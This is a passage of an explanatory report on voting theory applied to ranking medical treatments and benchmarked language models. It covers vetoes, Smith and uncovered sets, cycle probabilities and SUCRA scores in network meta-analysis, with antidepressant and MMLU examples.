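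| No cycles | At least one unbeaten alternative | Vetoes, under the further conditions below |

The benefit in the second row comes from work by Charles Plott, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. A panel can divide a long list of drugs among subcommittees, collect the drugs each subcommittee chooses and choose again from those. If "beats" is transitive, the final choice is the same however the panel divides the list.

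The drawback is the oligarchy described earlier, which decides only the pairs on which its members agree. If the group contains only early response and loss to follow-up due to adverse events, Hypericum wins alone because it ranks first on both. If the group contains only early remission and adverse events, low-dose SARI wins alone, so the panel's choice of group would in effect determine the drug.

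### Why excluding cycles creates vetoes

A criterion has a *veto* if an alternative can never beat one that the criterion ranks higher. Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1972 that a rule that excludes cycles still gives some criterion a veto if the rule accepts every profile and satisfies the Pareto condition, independence and positive responsiveness. Ferejohn and Grether list these conditions in *Some new impossibility theorems* (1977).

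Positive responsiveness is a strong requirement because it lets one criterion break any tie. In 1977, Julian Blau and Rajat Deb replaced it with neutrality, which treats all alternatives alike, and the weaker requirement that gaining support never hurts an alternative. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) reports that some criterion must then have a veto whenever there are at least as many alternatives as criteria, as with eight treatments and five outcomes.

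A profile with five of the treatments shows why:

| Outcome | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E |
| 2 | B, C, D, E, A |
| 3 | C, D, E, A, B |
| 4 | D, E, A, B, C |
| 5 | E, A, B, C, D |

A ranks above B on every outcome except the second, and B ranks above C on every outcome except the third. Likewise, C ranks above D, D above E, and E above A on four outcomes each. If no outcome had a veto, any four outcomes could decide a comparison. Each treatment would then beat the next, and E would beat A. To avoid this cycle, the rule must give at least one outcome a veto. If it treats the outcomes alike, they all have one, and a treatment can beat another only when it ranks higher on all five, which is dominance again.

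With fewer treatments, a rule can always leave at least one unbeaten without giving any single outcome a veto. Suppose there are five outcomes and one treatment beats another when at least four of them favour it. Each outcome's ranking must contradict at least one step of any cycle, so the five rankings produce at least five contradictions. Each step can be contradicted by only one outcome, so a cycle needs at least five treatments. With four or fewer, the rule therefore always leaves at least one treatment unbeaten (own calculation).

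When criteria outnumber alternatives, groups of criteria can hold the veto jointly. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) gives Blau and Deb's general result that if the criteria are divided in any way into no more groups than there are alternatives, at least one group can block any result that all its members oppose. For example, if ten criteria for ranking five alternatives are divided into pairs, at least one pair has a joint veto, however the pairs are chosen.

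Dropping neutrality doesn't remove the problem either. *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules* (Blair and Pollak, 1982) shows that if there are more alternatives than criteria, some criterion still has a veto over at least a certain number of pairs under Arrow's other conditions.

### Vetoes and safety limits

A veto, which looks arbitrary when one voter holds it in politics, may look like a safety rule in medicine. If adverse events have a veto, a drug with more adverse events cannot beat one with fewer, whatever its benefits. Borda's and Kemeny's rules lack this kind of protection.

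But a veto based on rankings is too strict to serve as a safety limit. On adverse events, placebo is ahead of NaSSa by 0.66 to 0.65. If that outcome had a veto, NaSSa could never beat placebo, however many more patients responded to NaSSa. A criterion with a veto also keeps its top alternative on the shortlist, since nothing can beat it. In the model that shares information between similar outcomes, placebo ranks first on loss to follow-up due to adverse events, so a veto for that outcome would always keep placebo on the shortlist.

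When several criteria have a veto, even fewer comparisons between alternatives are decided. If early response and adverse events both have one, neither SNRI nor placebo can beat the other, because SNRI does better on early response and placebo does better on adverse events.

A workable safety limit needs a measured level of harm. For example, a panel might exclude any drug that causes serious liver injury in more than one patient in a thousand. No benefit, however large, could then outweigh a breach of the limit, but small differences among drugs well below it would not exclude any of them. The panel still has to justify the number, especially for a drug just above it, and find a way to choose among the drugs that pass.

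### Three kinds of shortlist

Instead of demanding an alternative that nothing beats, a panel can use a rule that returns a shortlist even when the majorities form a cycle. Three common shortlists can all differ, as they do for these five alternatives and three criteria:

| Criterion | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | E, A, B, C, D |
| 2 | B, C, D, A, E |
| 3 | C, D, A, B, E |

By majority, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. D beats A but loses to B and C, and E loses to all the others.

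| Shortlist | Alternatives it contains | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Undominated set | Those that no other alternative dominates | A, B, C, E |
| Smith set, or top cycle | The smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it | A, B, C, D |
| Uncovered set | Those that no other alternative covers | A, B, C |

An alternative X *covers* another alternative Y if X beats Y by majority and also beats everything Y beats. C covers D because C beats D and also beats A and E, the only alternatives that D beats.

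The *undominated set* requires the least judgement but can be long. E stays on the list because it ranks first on one criterion, although it ranks last on the other two. If eight alternatives were ranked at random on each of five criteria, an average of 6.7 would be undominated, compared with 2.7 for two criteria (own calculation). Adding criteria therefore tends to make this shortlist less useful.

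The *Smith set* removes E but keeps D, even though C is better than D on every criterion. D stays because it beats A, A beats B and B beats C, so a chain of majority wins connects it to every other alternative. *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* (2021) calls the possible inclusion of dominated alternatives the main disadvantage of this set and describes Georges Bordes's remedy of removing them before finding the Smith set. Here that leaves A, B and C.

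The *uncovered set* limits the length of those chains. *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (2025) describes its members as the alternatives that can reach every other alternative in at most two majority wins. D needs three wins to reach C, so it is excluded. *Margin of Victory in Tournaments* (2020) explains that when no majorities tie, the uncovered set lies inside the Smith set, and both contain only the Condorcet winner if there is one.

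None of these shortlists can separate A, B and C, but a rule that also uses the size of each majority sometimes can. Holliday and Pacuit favour *Split Cycle*, which discards the smallest wins in every cycle and keeps the alternatives that are then undefeated. In Young's example with 60 voters, it discards A's narrow win over B, which leaves only B undefeated. In the profile above, every win in the cycle of A, B and C has the same margin, so all three remain.

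Split Cycle avoids vetoes by weakening both independence and the demand for a ranking. Information about a third alternative can cancel one alternative's defeat of another, but can never reverse it. Holliday and Pacuit show that weakening only one of the two conditions is not enough.

Brandl and Brandt allow mixtures of alternatives. Under their assumptions about how voters compare mixtures, only one rule satisfies Arrow's conditions and treats all voters alike. In Condorcet's cycle, it gives each alternative a one-third share. Shares make sense for a budget, but a patient who needs one drug would have to draw lots. A panel that doesn't want to leave the choice to chance needs a further judgement, such as an exchange rate between relief and side effects.

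### Two antidepressants on the shortlist

Under Borda's rule, Hypericum and low-dose SARI tie at 31 points each. Hypericum earns 29 points against the six dominated classes and two against low-dose SARI, while low-dose SARI earns 28 against the six and three against Hypericum. Removing the dominated classes eliminates Hypericum's one-point advantage and breaks the tie. Borda's rule then agrees with majority rule in choosing low-dose SARI by 3 to 2.

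This result is less fragile than the tie. If either or both of the differences of 0.01 that make SNRI and placebo dominated were reversed, one or both would return to the list. Borda's rule would still put low-dose SARI first, by 7 points to 6 with one of them back and by 11 to 10 with both (own calculations). The choice of statistical model matters more:

| Analysis | Undominated classes | Smith set | Borda's choice from the undominated classes |
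|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | Hypericum, low-dose SARI | Low-dose SARI | Low-dose SARI, 3 to 2 |
| Separate analyses | Hypericum, low-dose SARI, SNRI, rMAO-A, placebo | Hypericum | Hypericum, 15 to 14 |
| Model that shares information | Low-dose SARI, placebo | Low-dose SARI | Low-dose SARI, 4 to 1 |

(These are own calculations from the scores of Evrenoglou and colleagues, again without NRI.)

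Even in the standard model, the 3 to 2 result is weak evidence for low-dose SARI, because the outcomes overlap and the two drugs' scores differ by no more than 0.07 on any outcome. A doctor could reasonably choose between the drugs based on the patient's other medicines instead.

Removing dominated alternatives is a sensible first step when the list of criteria is complete, but it does not solve the general problem. In Condorcet's cycle, each alternative ranks first on one criterion, so none is dominated and the cycle remains. No alternative is dominated in the nine-criterion profile used to compare Borda with Kemeny either, and the two rules still choose different winners.

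Near-copies can also remain after the removal. If the trials had included a second preparation of Hypericum that ranked just above the first on early remission and just below it on the other four outcomes, neither preparation would dominate the other, and three alternatives would remain. Low-dose SARI would still win by majority, but under Borda's rule it would tie with the original Hypericum at 6 points each (own calculation).

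## How often do real criteria produce cycles and disagreements?

Pairwise majority gives a full ranking unless the majorities form a cycle or tie, so its usefulness depends on how often real criteria produce either. The usual baseline is *impartial culture*, a model in which each criterion's ranking is drawn independently, with every order equally likely.

### Cycles in random rankings

Three alternatives have six possible orders without ties, so three criteria have 6³ = 216 possible profiles. A cycle occurs only when the criteria's three rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB, or ACB, CBA and BAC. Each set can be assigned to the criteria in six ways, so 12 of the 216 profiles, or 5.6%, are cyclic.

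With four or more alternatives, there can be a Condorcet winner even when the majorities form a cycle among the other alternatives. The table therefore lists the chance of having no Condorcet winner separately from the chance of having no full ranking.

| Alternatives | No winner, 3 criteria | No full ranking, 3 criteria | No winner, 5 criteria | No full ranking, 5 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
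| 3 | 6% | 6% | 7% | 7% |
| 4 | 11% | 17% | 14% | 21% |
| 5 | 16% | 33% | 20% | 39% |
| 7 | 24% | 65% | 30% | 74% |

The chances of no winner and the whole row for three alternatives are our own calculations. The other figures come from a simulation in *Using Social Choice Function for Multi Criteria Decision Making Problems* (Orakçı and Özdemir, 2024), which counted how often Copeland's rule produced a tie. With an odd number of criteria, the Copeland scores all differ only if the pairwise majorities form a full ranking.

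*Kelly's conjectures on Condorcet winner probabilities for odd electorates* (2026) proves that adding two random criteria to an odd number of them, or adding one alternative, always makes a Condorcet winner less likely. The effect of extra criteria levels off. For three alternatives, the chance of no winner approaches 8.8%, according to a formula given by Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari in *Condorcet Winner Probabilities*. As the number of alternatives grows, however, the chance of a winner shrinks towards zero, according to Pittel (2025) in *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner*. With five criteria and a very long list of alternatives, making the list eight times as long cuts that chance to about a quarter of its previous value.

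If eight alternatives were ranked at random on five criteria, the same numbers as in the antidepressant example, there would be no Condorcet winner about 33% of the time (own calculation). Majority comparisons would produce a full ranking less than 26% of the time, but they do produce one for the antidepressant classes.

Cycles can be more common than they are with random rankings. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, found the lowest possible chance of a winner when the criteria's rankings are independent draws from the same distribution. The chance is lowest when each ranking is drawn at random from the orders ABC…, BC…A, C…AB and so on, which follow the same circle from different starting points. With three alternatives and three criteria, this raises the chance of a cycle from 5.6% to 22%. With eight alternatives and five criteria, there would be a winner only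 13% of the time (own calculations from her formula). Sauermann expects a winner to be more likely in most real choices than with random rankings, because some options are better than others by almost any standard.

### How often the rules agree

Orakçı and Özdemir mainly wanted to compare the Borda, Copeland, Kemeny and Dodgson rules. Dodgson's rule ranks alternatives higher if they need fewer swaps of adjacent alternatives in the rankings to become the Condorcet winner. The simulation generated 10,000 random profiles for each of 50 combinations of 3 to 7 rankings and 3 to 50 alternatives, or 500,000 profiles in all.

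Orakçı and Özdemir measured agreement between the rules with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. The average W ranged from 0.87 to 0.99, depending on the size of the profile. For five rankings of seven alternatives, it was 0.96.

A panel that needs one treatment can take only limited reassurance from these averages, because W gives first place no special importance. Two rankings of eight alternatives that differ only in the order of the top two still have a W of 0.99 (own calculation). The high averages for long lists also leave out Kemeny's rule, which Orakçı and Özdemir ran only on lists of up to seven alternatives.

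The disagreements in the smallest profiles come from cycles. With three alternatives and three, five or seven rankings, the rules failed to agree in 526, 659 and 715 simulated profiles. Copeland's rule produced a tie, which means the majorities formed a cycle, in the same number of profiles each time.

Ties were common. Averaged over all sizes, Borda's rule failed to give a complete ranking in 75% of profiles, Copeland's in 74% and Dodgson's in 83%. Many of these ties would not affect the choice of a winner, since a tie for last place counts as much as one for first. Copeland's rule did much worse with an even number of rankings. For three alternatives, it produced ties in 42% of profiles with four rankings but only 7% with five. (The paper's abstract reports the opposite pattern, but its tables are clear.)

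All these profiles were random, so the simulation can't show how often the rules disagree on real criteria, which are usually related to one another.

### Single-peaked rankings

Some kinds of agreement between criteria make cycles impossible. A panel that can count on such agreement does not need a rule that meets Arrow's unrestricted domain condition.

The best-known condition is *single-peakedness*. A profile is single-peaked if the alternatives can be placed along a line so that, on every criterion, they get steadily worse as you move away from the best one in either direction. Doses of one drug are a plausible example. The high dose may be best for symptoms, the low dose for side effects, and the medium dose for keeping patients in treatment, since some leave because a low dose doesn't work and others because a high dose makes them ill.

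Duncan Black proved in 1948 that a single-peaked profile with an odd number of criteria always gives a full majority ranking. The proof has two steps:

1. Sort the criteria by where their favourites lie on the line, and let M be the favourite of the middle criterion. Take any alternative X to the left of M. More than half of the criteria have their favourite at M or to its right, and all of them rank M above X, because X is farther from their favourite in the same direction. The same argument works for alternatives to the right, so M beats every other alternative.
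2. Delete M. The remaining alternatives are still single-peaked along the same line, so one of them beats all the rest and takes second place. Repeating this step gives the whole ranking.

With an even number of criteria, ties can keep majority comparisons from forming a ranking, even when the criteria are single-peaked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two rankings, CAB and BCA, which are single-peaked along the line B, C, A. A ties with B and B ties with C, but C beats A. One of Moulin's remedies is to add a fixed "phantom" ranking that is single-peaked along the same line. A panel with four outcomes could choose such a ranking in advance to break ties.

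Treatments of different kinds rarely lie on a line. If a profile is single-peaked, only the treatments at the two ends of the line can come last on any outcome. In the antidepressant example, placebo, TCA and NaSSa each come last on at least one outcome, so the profile is not single-peaked.

### Group-separable and nearly identical rankings

A profile is *group-separable* if every set of three or more alternatives can be split into two groups so that each criterion ranks one whole group above the other. Which group ranks higher may differ between criteria. For example, two similar tricyclics may both rank above placebo on every benefit outcome and below it on every harm outcome.

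Among any three alternatives A, B and C, the split leaves one by itself, say A. Every criterion ranks A either above both B and C or below both, so the criteria that favour A over B are the same ones that favour A over C. A therefore beats both or loses to both by majority, and cannot be part of a cycle with them. If there are no ties, a longer cycle would contain a cycle of three, so there are no cycles of any length.

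The third condition is that any two criteria disagree on at most one pair of alternatives. This pair must be the same for all the criteria, because if two criteria differed from a third on different pairs, they would differ from each other on both pairs. The criteria therefore agree on every other pair. In a cycle of A over B, B over C and C over A, at least two of the results, say B over C and C over A, would be unanimous. Every criterion would then rank B above A, so A could not beat B.

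This condition cannot be relaxed even slightly, because any two of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB disagree on only two pairs, yet all three together form Condorcet's cycle.

Each of these conditions guarantees a full ranking, but a profile can have a full ranking without meeting any of them. The antidepressant profile meets none of the three and still has no cycle (own calculation).

### Accuracy and speed as criteria for language models

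Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, tested these conditions on published results for 22 language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The models had answered multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from the MMLU exam collection. The six criteria were four slightly different measures of accuracy, the time taken and the length of the output. For the last two, lower values were better.

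Gordienko and colleagues formed 83 sets of three to nine models and 42 sets of three to six metrics. Each combination gave one profile per subject, for a total of 198,702. Pairwise majority gave a full ranking in 93.65% of these profiles, compared with 66.64% of random profiles of the same sizes.

The profiles overlap heavily, since all of them come from about 7,500 scores. The choice of metrics also made a large difference, as the results for sets of three show:

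| Metrics in the set | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Full majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

In the second row, the two accuracy metrics nearly always agree, so they outvote the efficiency metric and the majority ranking is essentially a ranking by accuracy. The 99.94% therefore doesn't show a good balance between accuracy and efficiency.

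The last row is the best test of criteria that measure different things, and its results were no better than chance. Random profiles of the same sizes would be single-peaked 46% of the time and would give a full majority ranking about 82% of the time (the second figure was calculated for this report). Only four of the 42 metric sets contain fewer than two accuracy metrics, so the overall rate of 93.65% mostly reflects sets in which several criteria measure nearly the same thing.

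Gordienko and colleagues also examined two collections of datasets used to test classifiers (programs that sort data into categories). PMLB compares six classifiers on accuracy and two measures of how well they cope with altered data. OpenML compares seven on accuracy, training time and test time. Brackets in the table show the rate expected from random rankings (own calculations, partly from Orakçı and Özdemir's simulation).

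| Data | Criteria | Full majority ranking | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Accuracy, time, length | 81% (82%) | 84% (89%) |
| PMLB | Accuracy, two kinds of robustness | 81% (52%) | 95% (80%) |
| OpenML | Accuracy, training time, test time | 50% (35%) | 76% (76%) |

PMLB's three criteria are closely related, and its results are far better than random rankings would give. When accuracy conflicts with speed, a winner is no more common than in random rankings, and on MMLU it is less common. This fits Sauermann's result that random rankings are not the worst case.

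On OpenML, 40 of the 80 datasets gave a full ranking, although only four met any of the sufficient conditions. Another 21 gave a winner but no full ranking. In 18 of the remaining 19, the Smith set was smaller than the full list and so provided a shortlist.

The winner was also more stable than the full ranking. Gordienko and colleagues repeatedly resampled the exam questions for the MMLU profiles that had a full ranking on accuracy, time and length. The original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of samples, while the whole ranking stayed the same in 75.6%.

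### Finding a cycle is not the same as measuring a rate

Gordienko and colleagues also report cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. This is compatible with a full ranking in 93.65% of profiles, because that percentage covers a fixed collection of profiles, while the search for cycles counted a subject if any three models formed a cycle on any three metrics.

Such a search has many chances to find a cycle. With 22 models and six metrics, there are 1,540 sets of three models and 20 sets of three metrics, or 30,800 combinations for each subject. If the rankings were random, about 1,700 of these would be cyclic (own calculation). The search also used a different set of six metrics, which included only one of the four accuracy measures and so had fewer near-duplicate metrics.

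One of the cycles is in formal logic. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. GPT-4 answers 65% of the questions correctly and GPT-3.5 only 40%, but GPT-3.5 wins their comparison because it is 0.08 seconds faster and its output is a fraction of a byte shorter on average. Anyone willing to say how much accuracy they would give up for a given gain in speed could easily resolve this cycle.

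In a similar search, Gordienko and colleagues looked for changes of order under a rule equivalent to Borda's. For each subject, they ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average place on accuracy, time and length, then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, at least one pair of the original models changed order. In world history, for example, adding a Llama 2 model that was less accurate than all the others moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth. The Llama 2 model was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude 3 Opus. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, and a subject counted if even one pair reversed, so the figure of 44 does not mean that most pairs are unstable.

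### Diversity against stability

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats the tasks in a benchmark as voters and the models as candidates. It defines a benchmark's diversity as 1 − W, where W is Kendall's measure of agreement between the tasks' rankings. It then measures how far the overall ranking can move after a change that should not matter.

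In benchmarks that average scores, replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones can reverse the order of pairs of models. Across seven such benchmarks, the largest share of pairs that this could reverse had a correlation of 0.96 with the benchmark's diversity. It could reverse up to 11% of pairs in GLUE, a set of similar language tasks with a diversity of 0.16, and up to 54% in OpenLLM, which mixes mathematics, science and common sense and has a diversity of 0.82.

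For eleven benchmarks that use only rankings, the change was adding weaker models to a list of the top 20%. The correlation with diversity was lower, at 0.61. In more than half of these benchmarks, some model could move by at least half the length of the list.

These are worst cases, because Zhang and Hardt used an algorithm that searches for the most damaging change. The random answers in the first kind of change shrink every gap between models on a task by the same proportion, which affects an average in the same way as giving the task less weight. So the result for averaged scores means that weights matter more when the criteria disagree more, as one would expect.

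By the same measure, the five antidepressant outcomes have a diversity of 0.47, while five random rankings would average 0.80 (own calculations). The outcomes conflict much less than random rankings would, but more than the GLUE tasks do.

### What carries over to treatments

The rates from these studies do not apply to medicine. They depend on which models and metrics the researchers chose, and a drug's benefits and harms need not conflict the way a program's accuracy and speed do. Estimating a rate for treatments would require many network meta-analyses that each rank one set of treatments on several outcomes.

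The effect of related criteria may carry over, and the antidepressant data allow a small check. The five outcomes form ten sets of three. Six contain both benefit outcomes or both loss-to-follow-up outcomes, and none has a cycle. The other four combine one benefit outcome, adverse events and one loss-to-follow-up outcome, and two of them have a cycle (own calculations). In both cycles, rMAO-A beats SNRI, SNRI beats NaSSa, and NaSSa beats rMAO-A.

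This is a single example, but it matches the pattern in the language-model data. It also shows that a panel can avoid cycles by using several versions of the same outcome, although this double-counts that outcome.

In this example, no cycle affects first place, because all ten sets have a Condorcet winner. The winner is low-dose SARI in seven sets and Hypericum in the other three.

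## How are treatments ranked on a single outcome?

Each of the five rankings in the antidepressant example comes from sorting the treatments by SUCRA score, which already combines thousands of simulated rankings into one number. This calculation is a form of Borda's rule, so it has the same weaknesses.

### From trials to simulated rankings

Network meta-analysis compares each pair of treatments using direct evidence from trials of one against the other and indirect evidence through a common comparator. If drug A lowers a symptom score by 5 points more than placebo, and drug B by 3 points more than placebo, the indirect estimate is that A lowers it by 2 points more than B. This estimate carries the uncertainty of both comparisons with placebo. *Predictive P-score for treatment ranking in Bayesian network meta-analysis* explains that combining indirect evidence with direct trials of A against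 B can make the estimate more precise.

The analysis produces a range of plausible effects for each treatment. A computer can draw thousands of sets of effects from these ranges, with more plausible values drawn more often, and rank the treatments within each set. The share of sets in which a treatment holds a given rank estimates its probability of holding that rank.

*A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* gives an example with three treatments and 10,000 draws. Treatment A ranks first in 5,000 draws, second in 4,000 and third in 1,000, so its rank probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. There are several ways to summarise them:

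- The *probability of being best* is the probability of ranking first, here 0.5.
- The *mean rank* is the average over all draws, here 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.6.
- *SUCRA*, short for "surface under the cumulative ranking curve", averages the probabilities of being in the top one, the top two and so on, stopping one short of the full list. Here it is (0.5 + 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.7.

For K treatments, let F(r) be the probability of ranking r-th or better. Then

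SUCRA = [F(1) + F(2) + … + F(K − 1)] / (K − 1)

A draw in which the treatment has rank R counts towards F(R) and every later term up to F(K − 1), which makes K − R terms. Averaged over all the draws, the sum in brackets is K minus the mean rank, so

SUCRA = (K − mean rank) / (K − 1)

In the example, this gives (3 − 1.6) ÷ 2 = 0.7 again. A treatment that always ranks first scores 1 and one that always ranks last scores 0. The treatments' scores always average 0.5.

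Rücker and Schwarzer (2015), in *Ranking treatments in frequentist network meta-analysis works without resampling methods*, derive this formula and propose the *P-score*, which needs no simulation. For each pair of treatments x and y, they divide the difference between the estimated effects by its standard error, then use the normal distribution to turn the result into a degree of certainty P(x, y) that x is better than y. The P-score of x is the average of P(x, y) over all its competitors y.

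SUCRA and P-scores are nearly identical in practice. For early response in the antidepressant data, Hypericum has a SUCRA of 0.897 and a P-score of 0.894. TCA and SNRI swap ranks between the two scores, but Rücker and Schwarzer attribute this to differences in the estimated effects, which came from different statistical methods.

### Simulated draws as voters

Suppose each draw is a voter. A treatment with rank R has K − R treatments below it, so this voter gives it K − R Borda points. SUCRA is therefore the average Borda count per draw, divided by the maximum of K − 1. The P-score adds up the same points opponent by opponent, like the row sums in the table of pairwise counts. The probability of being best is a share of first-place votes. (This comparison with voting is the report's own reading.)

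Sorting treatments by their estimated effects also matches a voting rule, pairwise majority. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, x beats y in more than half of the draws exactly when x has the better estimate, however imprecise the estimates are. The majorities therefore follow the order of the estimates and cannot form a cycle.

These rules can disagree when some treatments have much less evidence than others. Suppose drug C has had few trials, so its simulated effect is sometimes far better than those of A and B and sometimes far worse:

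| Share of draws | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40% | C, A, B |
| 35% | A, B, C |
| 25% | B, A, C |

The next table shows the results, and its last column shows them after adding a new drug D to the list. This drug beats A and B in every draw but loses to C in the 40% of draws where C ranks first (own calculations).

| Drug | Probability of being best | Mean rank | SUCRA | SUCRA with D in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
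| A | 35% | 1.65 | 0.675 | 0.450 |
| B | 25% | 2.15 | 0.425 | 0.283 |
| C | 40% | 2.20 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| D | – | – | – | 0.867 |

Without D, drug C has the highest probability of being best, but it also has the lowest SUCRA and comes last in 60% of draws.

Adding D puts C above B, although B still beats C in 60% of draws. B never beats D, so its score falls, while C beats D often enough to keep its score. SUCRA, like Borda's rule, can therefore change the order of two treatments when the list of treatments changes. Ranking by the estimates avoids this, as long as the new drug's trials don't change the other estimates.

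The same thing can happen with real data. In Rücker and Schwarzer's analysis of ten diabetes treatments, metformin and pioglitazone have almost equal estimated effects on blood sugar, but pioglitazone's estimate is less precise. Pioglitazone has the higher probability of being best (23% against 15%), while metformin has the higher P-score (0.782 against 0.775). If the list contained only metformin, pioglitazone, rosiglitazone and placebo, pioglitazone would have the higher P-score, 0.61 against 0.59 (own calculation from the published pairwise values).

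Pioglitazone's effect is estimated less precisely than metformin's, so pioglitazone has a better chance of beating rosiglitazone, the strongest drug (0.32 against 0.26), but a worse chance of beating weaker drugs such as acarbose (0.82 against 0.87). Each weaker drug in the list therefore favors metformin over pioglitazone in the ranking.

*Introducing the treatment hierarchy question in network meta-analysis* (Salanti, Nikolakopoulou and colleagues, 2020) describes how imprecision generally lowers a treatment's SUCRA if its competitors have worse estimates and raises it if they have better ones. In one hypothetical example, treatment A has the best estimate and a SUCRA of 75%. When the standard deviation of A's effect increases from 3 to 10, A's SUCRA falls below B's, and at 15 it falls below C's too, although A still has the best estimate.

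The list also affects the scores in the antidepressant example. The eight scores for adverse events average 0.50, but those for loss to follow-up average 0.56 (own calculation) because they include wins over NRI, the class the example leaves out.

### How often the metrics disagree

*Agreement between ranking metrics in network meta-analysis* (Chiocchia, Nikolakopoulou and colleagues, 2020) re-analysed 232 published networks, each with at least four treatments, and ranked the treatments in each one by probability of being best, by SUCRA and by estimated effect. The table gives the median of each measure of agreement, with the range of the middle half of networks in brackets.

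| Metrics compared | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ | Top-weighted τ | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being best and SUCRA | 0.90 (0.80–0.96) | 0.80 (0.67–0.91) | 0.78 (0.60–0.90) | 0.85 (0.72–0.96) |
| Probability of being best and estimated effect | 0.90 (0.80–0.97) | 0.80 (0.69–0.91) | 0.79 (0.65–0.90) | 0.88 (0.79–1) |
| SUCRA and estimated effect | 1 (0.99–1) | 1 (0.95–1) | 1 (0.93–1) | 1 (0.91–1) |

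All four measures equal 1 for identical rankings. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders, so 0.80 means that 90% of pairs agree. In a network of six treatments, the median size, one or two of the 15 pairs would then be reversed. The top-weighted version of τ gives more weight to the first places. Average overlap covers only the top half of the list, in networks of at least six treatments.

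SUCRA and the estimated effects usually give the same ranking, so the choice between them seldom matters. The probability of being best is more of a concern, partly because it was the most popular metric. The original publications reported it for 36% of the networks and SUCRA for 7%. None of the four measures of agreement directly shows how often two metrics rank different treatments first.

Rankings from different methods agreed less when a network's estimates were imprecise or differed widely in precision. The clearest case is a network of nine treatments for high blood pressure, ranked on deaths from any cause. "Conventional" therapy was tested in only one trial, and its estimated risk of death relative to placebo had a confidence interval from 0.21 to 3.44. It ranked first by probability of being best, tied for third by estimated effect, and ranked sixth by SUCRA.

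Chiocchia and colleagues then reduced the standard error of this trial's result from 0.7 to an artificial 0.01. Conventional therapy fell to third by probability of being best and rose to fourth by SUCRA, although its estimated effect did not change.

Such extreme imbalances were rare, but low-dose SARI, with five trial arms, may be one in the antidepressant example. Rücker and Schwarzer cite simulations by Kibret and colleagues in which treatments with few studies ranked too high and those with many ranked too low.

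### What does "best" mean?

Salanti and colleagues argue that critics are wrong to call ranking metrics misleading, because each metric correctly answers a different question:

| Metric | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Estimated effect | Which treatment has the best estimated average outcome? |
| Probability of being best | Which treatment is most likely to have the best average outcome? |
| SUCRA | Which treatment beats the largest share of its competitors? |

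They recommend stating this *treatment hierarchy question* in the review's protocol, before seeing the results. According to an earlier study they cite, none of 232 network meta-analyses defined what would make a treatment preferable.

The ranking can change with the question asked. In a made-up example about cholesterol drugs, drug B has the lowest estimated average level, but drug C is the most likely to bring the average below a target of 2.5 mmol/L because its estimate is more precise. Comparing only two treatments usually avoids this disagreement, because the one with the better estimate is then also more likely to be better.

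The question should also specify the patients. When treatment effects vary with patient characteristics, the ranking has to be for a particular patient profile, as Wigle and Moodie (2026) show in *Personalized treatment hierarchies in Bayesian network meta-analysis*.

Stating the question in advance stops reviewers from choosing whichever metric favours their preferred drug, but the question may still not be worth asking. Chiocchia, White and Salanti (2022), in *The complexity underlying treatment rankings*, doubt that patients need to know which treatment is most likely to have the largest effect. SUCRA has a similar weakness, because a drug's score includes its wins over treatments that nobody would prescribe, and those wins don't help a patient.

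### Differences too small to matter

SUCRA counts a lead of any size as a win. *Ranking of treatments in network meta-analysis* (Curteis, Wigle and colleagues, 2025) instead requires a lead of at least the *minimally important difference*, the smallest difference between treatments that patients or doctors would find meaningful. Treatments closer than this can tie within a draw, and tied treatments each get the average of the ranks they would have held. For example, two treatments tied for second and third place both get a rank of 2.5.

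They applied this to five treatments for Parkinson's disease, ranked by how much each reduces "off" time, the periods when symptoms return between doses. The minimally important difference was one hour.

| Treatment | SUCRA | Adjusted SUCRA |
|---|---|---|
| Pramipexole | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Cabergoline | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Bromocriptine | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Ropinirole | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Placebo | 0.09 | 0.29 |

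Cabergoline's apparent lead over bromocriptine and ropinirole shrinks, and all three now have the same median rank as placebo. Pramipexole still stands out. In the diabetes data, a threshold of 0.3 percentage points of HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, barely changed the scores.

The threshold is a matter of judgement. The one-hour figure originally described a meaningful change within one patient, not a difference between treatments, and Curteis and colleagues used it only as an illustration.

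*Producing treatment hierarchies in network meta-analysis using probabilistic models and treatment-choice criteria* (Evrenoglou, Nikolakopoulou and colleagues, 2026) applies a threshold to the estimates instead of the draws. Its *treatment-choice criterion* starts from the smallest benefit that would justify preferring one treatment over another. If that benefit is an odds ratio of 1.20, for example, the range of equivalence runs from 0.83 (1/1.20) to 1.20. Two treatments tie if their estimated odds ratio lies inside this range, or if its confidence interval extends beyond both ends. Otherwise, the treatment with the better estimate is preferred.

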